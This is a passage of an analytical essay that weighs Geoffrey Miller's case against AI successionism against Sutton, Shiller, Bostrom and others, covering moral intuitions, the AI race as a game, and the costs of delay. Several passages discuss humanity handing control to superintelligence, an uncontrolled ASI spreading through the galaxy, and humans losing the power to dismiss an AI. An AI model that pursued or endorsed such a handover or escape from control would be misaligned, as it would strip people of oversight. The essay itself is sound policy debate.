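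Miller's own view of moral intuitions makes his case harder to defend. On 27 January 2023 he posted about evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that if moral intuitions evolved because they helped people survive and reproduce, people have little reason to think those intuitions are true. He found these arguments very persuasive and had taught a version of them for decades. Philosophers usually direct them at moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, says the evidence behind these arguments suggests that the moral sense evolved chiefly to promote cooperation in small groups. Such a sense could be useful without detecting any moral truths.

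A philosophy student replied to Miller that critics of the argument see the evolutionary details as a red herring, because any causal story about where intuitions come from would raise the same problem. Miller thought the details mattered hugely. He wrote that people have good reason to trust their perception of nearby objects, because selection would have favoured accuracy. But if kin selection, which favours genes that lead animals to help their relatives, made people give extra weight to their own children, he argued, they shouldn't trust that intuition as an impartial guide to what is good.

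Miller's hopes for his own descendants fit this description as well as almost any wish, so by his own test he should not treat them as evidence of what would be best for the universe. He told Shapira that he wants the same for everyone else on the planet, which is more generous but still favours one species. Sutton's argument has the same problem, because when he invites people to see AIs as offspring, he relies on the same parental feelings and extends them to things that share no genes with anyone. Shiller is less vulnerable to this objection because he appeals to impartial concern for whoever would have the better life, and kin selection is unlikely to have produced that concern.

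The debunking argument may be unsound. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* examines the evolutionary hypotheses of two leading debunkers, Sharon Street and Richard Joyce, and raises empirical and theoretical doubts about them. Miller could also avoid the problem by claiming only that he and a great many other people want humanity to continue, since a wish doesn't have to be true to deserve some weight. This would not prove Sutton wrong about what is good, but Miller could still object to anyone deciding the matter for everyone else.

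## Where the two sides disagree and what would settle it

Evidence could settle part of the dispute between Miller and the successionists, such as whether an ASI would cure ageing. They also disagree about whether people may care more about their own descendants than about machines with better lives. That is a moral question, and new facts can only change how much the answer matters.

### May people put humanity first?

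When Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist, Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human," as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* Miller likewise admits to a bias in favour of his "literal, biological descendants".

People normally use the word speciesism for neglecting the interests of beings that already exist, such as pigs in factory farms. A machine that nobody has built has no interests to neglect, so Miller can refuse to create successors without wronging them, just as a couple who decide not to have a child wrong no one. The charge of speciesism would have more force once conscious machines existed. If they could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore their suffering just because they were machines. Miller's love for his family could justify favouring them, but not harming the machines or ignoring their suffering.

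This reply doesn't answer Derek Shiller's case for replacement, because he thinks people should use limited resources to create the best lives they can. But many people who care equally about every existing being deny that anyone has a duty to create happy new ones, let alone to die out to make room for them.

Miller's preference is also broader than it sounds. Anyone who has descendants alive in 10,000 years will probably be an ancestor of nearly everyone alive then, so caring about one's own line that far ahead amounts to caring about humanity. But most of those people will have inherited none of that ancestor's DNA, and a successionist can reasonably ask why such a weak tie should count for more than the tie to machines that learned from human writing.

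Sigal Samuel, replying to the successionists in Vox, argues that value is always value to someone. If she is right, there is no neutral viewpoint from which humans could be "holding the universe back", as Sutton put it, and no reason to care how much energy a civilization uses unless somebody benefits. Her objection is weaker against Daniel Faggella's view, since a conscious machine would be someone too. It is also weaker against Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), who hold in *Human Extinction and AI* that humans have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. A machine could in principle be all three, and they suggest that a successor might preserve that value and pass it on if human extinction ever became unavoidable.

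Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, at first thought Page's and Musk's values were irreconcilable, but then found he could imagine some futures in which he would side with Page and others in which he would side with Musk. A reliable test for machine consciousness would probably do more to reduce the disagreement than further argument about speciesism. Faggella would join Miller in opposing the machines if the test showed that they felt nothing. Miller would owe machines that could feel some consideration, but he wouldn't necessarily have to hand the planet over to them.

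### What humanity might owe to aliens

Miller's warning about self-replicating probes doesn't depend on favouring humans. Talking to Shapira, he called an ASI that spreads through the galaxy this way an "aggressive hegemonic swarm", a term from Iain M. Banks. In his view, any civilization without its own ASI would be defenceless against it, and humanity would be to blame. He therefore thinks nobody should release an ASI unless it is "provably good" and certain to stay that way. Ten years earlier, he and his co-author Peter Todd gave a talk on the opposite danger, the extreme risks of sending messages to aliens.

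Successionists who claim to take the point of view of the universe should find this argument hard to dismiss, because aliens are part of the universe. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, made a similar point. The commenter argued that the existence of other civilizations doesn't depend on what people on Earth do, so even someone who cares only about beings that exist anyway has a reason to put the quality of a superintelligence before the speed of its launch. The commenter compared a reckless launch to bringing an antisocial child to a birthday party without first teaching it how to behave.

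Miller conceded that a swarm might be acceptable in an empty galaxy, but he was discussing harm to aliens and did not necessarily mean that human extinction would be fine there. The concession does make this argument depend on whether the galaxy contains other civilizations, which nobody knows. Finding one would greatly strengthen the argument, and centuries of finding none would weaken it, though even a small chance of destroying someone else's world is worth taking seriously.

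The argument also supports only part of Miller's opposition to successionism. It applies to any civilization that would mistreat aliens, including a human one, so it counts against an uncontrolled ASI but not against a successor that treated aliens well.

### How much change still counts as continuity?

After Miller posted his 2025 speech on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether he really opposed transhumanism or atheism. The reader would have found that surprising in an evolutionary psychologist, but thought that if Miller didn't share conservatives' fears, it was manipulative to speak to them as though he did. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and now called himself an agnostic. He had no objection to regenerative medicine, polygenic screening (in which parents choose among embryos based on many genes), or "modest, gradual" genetic changes that made each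 generation a little healthier or smarter. He rejected the radical replacement of humanity by artificial superintelligences, and any transhumanism that had turned into "contempt for humanity-as-it-is".

His conservative audience could hardly have guessed this position from the speech, but it is coherent, because wanting people to be healthier is very different from wanting there to be no people. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, also rejects what he calls a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism.

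But small changes add up. A trait that grew by 1% in each generation would be about fifty times as large after 10,000 years. Miller has written that a few generations of embryo selection could probably produce much smarter people within a century or two, although they would still think far more slowly than machines. So his line can't depend on how different the last generation is from the first. It would be better to base it on the link between each generation and the next. Enhanced children would still have human parents who chose the changes, raised them and could understand them, whereas an ASI that replaced humanity would break that link. Gradual change isn't enough by itself, because people could also hand their work, decisions and finally their whole civilization to machines a little at a time.

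Miller's comments on Banks's Culture novels make the two sides harder to separate. He discovered the novels as a postdoc in the early 1990s and says they shaped much of his thinking about superintelligence. He told Shapira that the humans who live under the Culture's artificial Minds are "basically just fun little pets", but he also said that this could realistically be the best possible outcome.

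Later in the same interview, he said losing paid work would be so harmful because earning a living lets families survive without depending entirely on a government or an ASI. Once machines or the state controlled everyone's food and housing, he said, people would be wards of the state, and eventually somebody would ask why all these people were needed. The humans in the Culture are in that position, and they do well because Banks wrote the Minds as kind.

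Miller's views fit together if he cares most about his descendants surviving and living well, and values human control mainly as protection. He can then admire the Culture, answer "maybe" when asked about an eventual handover to a good AI, and still oppose building ASI today, because nobody can guarantee that the machines would stay kind. On this reading, his disagreement with people who want to hand authority to AI is more about timing and safety than about the eventual outcome.

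Miller may instead care most about who decides humanity's future. He told Shapira that people in general, not the AI industry, should decide how long human civilization lasts. His answer to a hypothetical case would show whether he cares more about this or about his descendants. Suppose that in a thousand years everyone freely decided to have no more children and leave the world to machines. Miller should object if he cares most about his descendants, but accept the decision if he cares most about choice. Accepting it would bring him closer to Sutton, who says that change should be voluntary.

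In practice, a lot depends on whether people could take back their authority. A government that lets an AI run the power grid but can dismiss it next year has given up little. If nobody could dismiss it, human control would end, even if everyone had voted for the arrangement.

### Could rivals agree to stop?

Sutton thinks succession is inevitable partly because no one can make the whole world agree. Miller thinks the world's main rivals could agree, out of self-interest, to stop racing to build ASI. He told Shapira that "whoever builds ASI first loses", along with everyone else. He therefore denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building ASI regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built it.

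Formal models of the race support both views. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe does not deter the racers, because the same risk appears in everyone's payoff and cancels out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that pausing becomes a country's best response once the risk passes a threshold. It uses an estimate of 15% for the chance of catastrophe.

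A made-up example shows how both results can arise. Suppose the country that builds an ASI gains 10 points and its rival loses 10 if the ASI works, and both lose 100 if it goes wrong. If both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first, and the risk of failure is the same whether one builds or both do.

At a 50% risk of catastrophe, a country whose rival has stopped can expect zero points if it stops too and −45 if it builds, so it should stop. If the rival is going to build anyway, the country can expect −55 if it stands aside and −50 if it races, so it should race. The risk of catastrophe lowers both of those figures by 50 points. With these numbers, building is the better choice even when the rival has stopped if the risk is below about 9%. At 5%, for example, the race is the prisoner's dilemma that Miller says it isn't.

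Miller is right about the incentives if both governments think the risk is high and each can check that the other has stopped. Recognizing the danger isn't enough to make a country stop if it expects another country to cause the disaster anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the racers as stuck in a collective action problem, in which no racer's restraint does any good until the others act too.

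Miller's evidence that China would cooperate is thin. He taught online for a year at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and told Keller that his students thought in terms of generations. He thinks China is patient and mostly defensive, and would see that if AI is good for humanity, it will still be good in a hundred years. But he admitted he didn't know whether China's leaders understood the risk of extinction. Keller replied that a country that believes its power has peaked may decide to act before it gets weaker.

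The American side looks no more promising. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether an ASI would be aligned. It cites September 2026 news coverage of Trump playing down calls for a slowdown. It adds that some people see misalignment as a reason to race, which makes sense if they trust their own side to build a safer ASI than their rival would.

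A treaty with working inspections would be good evidence for Miller, especially if it survived a period of bad relations between the two countries. It wouldn't refute Sutton, because his prediction has no deadline. But a ban that lasted a century would give Miller much of what he wants, whatever happened afterwards.

### What delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, more than six billion would die during the century Miller is willing to wait. If a superintelligence could have saved most of them, the delay would mean billions of avoidable deaths.

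Miller doesn't believe artificial superintelligence could cure all diseases, at least not quickly. He gave two reasons in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, posted in March 2026. The first is that AI learned to produce language, art and music from billions of real examples, but there is no comparable store of molecular data on human bodies. He guessed in a comment that scientists have perhaps 0.01% of the data they would need to cure ageing. The second is that AI companies could improve their systems quickly because people can judge a picture or a paragraph in seconds, but nobody can judge that fast whether a drug will still be safe after twenty years. Miller would rather spend the money on longevity research than on AI, which he thinks would increase that field's funding at least a hundredfold.

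One commenter replied that an ASI could generate its own data by running trillions of experiments on tiny tissue samples, testing treatments on short-lived animals, and studying some of the more than 20,000 bodies donated to science each year. The commenter added that it might simulate biology from individual atoms upwards. Miller called this wildly speculative and predicted that the first several thousand patients to receive cell-repairing nanobots would die gruesomely. The commenter still thought an aligned ASI could plausibly find a cure for ageing quickly, but wanted to pause before building one because it would be dangerous.

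Another commenter expected a cure to take perhaps a decade, and thought China would give an AI the medical data that Americans might withhold. A third agreed with Miller and said that curing death is so much harder than winning a mathematics olympiad that the two aren't comparable.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 weaken Miller's claim about data more than his claim about feedback. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, reported in February that AI systems had solved frontier proofs, and much more followed in the autumn. These results make it hard to argue that AI can only rework what people have already done. But a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while no one can check a treatment for ageing that way. Medical AI that finds tumours in scans does save lives, but Miller already supports this narrow kind of AI, and finding a tumour is very different from stopping a body from ageing.

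In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate what people would lose by delaying superintelligence. He says that developing it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, which is Miller's comparison. In his simplest case, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch, because they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when the risk is below about 97%.

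He then allows for research that makes the launch safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, Miller's figure in July 2025, and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting saves some people from a failed launch but lets others die of ordinary causes. In Bostrom's formula the two balance when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the speed at which the risk falls. With his numbers this is (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105), or about 19%. The risk takes 9.4 years to get there, and by then about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died.

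Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high. He gets it by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a short delay. With a more realistic rate of 1%, the best wait under the same formula is about seventeen years, by which time the risk has fallen to 8%. That is still far short of the centuries Miller has in mind.

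The results also depend on other assumptions. If safety research achieves nothing, as Miller's hunch that alignment is unsolvable would imply, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately at a 50% risk, because waiting gains nothing. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is never to launch. And if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 33%, or to 67% if life also becomes twice as good. Miller doubts that superintelligence would extend life much and puts the risk at well over 50%, so he could accept Bostrom's method and still refuse to launch.

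Miller would probably object more to the method in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* because it counts only the interests of people alive now, which gives his descendants in 10,000 years no weight. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent. A critic on LessWrong said that existing people do care about humanity's future, and that Bostrom had written as though his framework were a sensible guide to policy. Another commenter pointed to surveys by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. In the discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, all things considered. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

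Bostrom and Miller agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom also expects that AI just short of superintelligence would not cut death rates quickly, because new treatments would still need clinical trials. He warns that a ban that grew out of a movement to stigmatize superintelligence would be especially likely to become permanent, though Miller would not see that as a great loss. Bostrom accepts that good anti-ageing treatments would make waiting much less harmful. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a safer launch. If narrow AI helped to find such a treatment, Miller would have been too pessimistic about AI and medicine, but the delay he wants would do much less harm.
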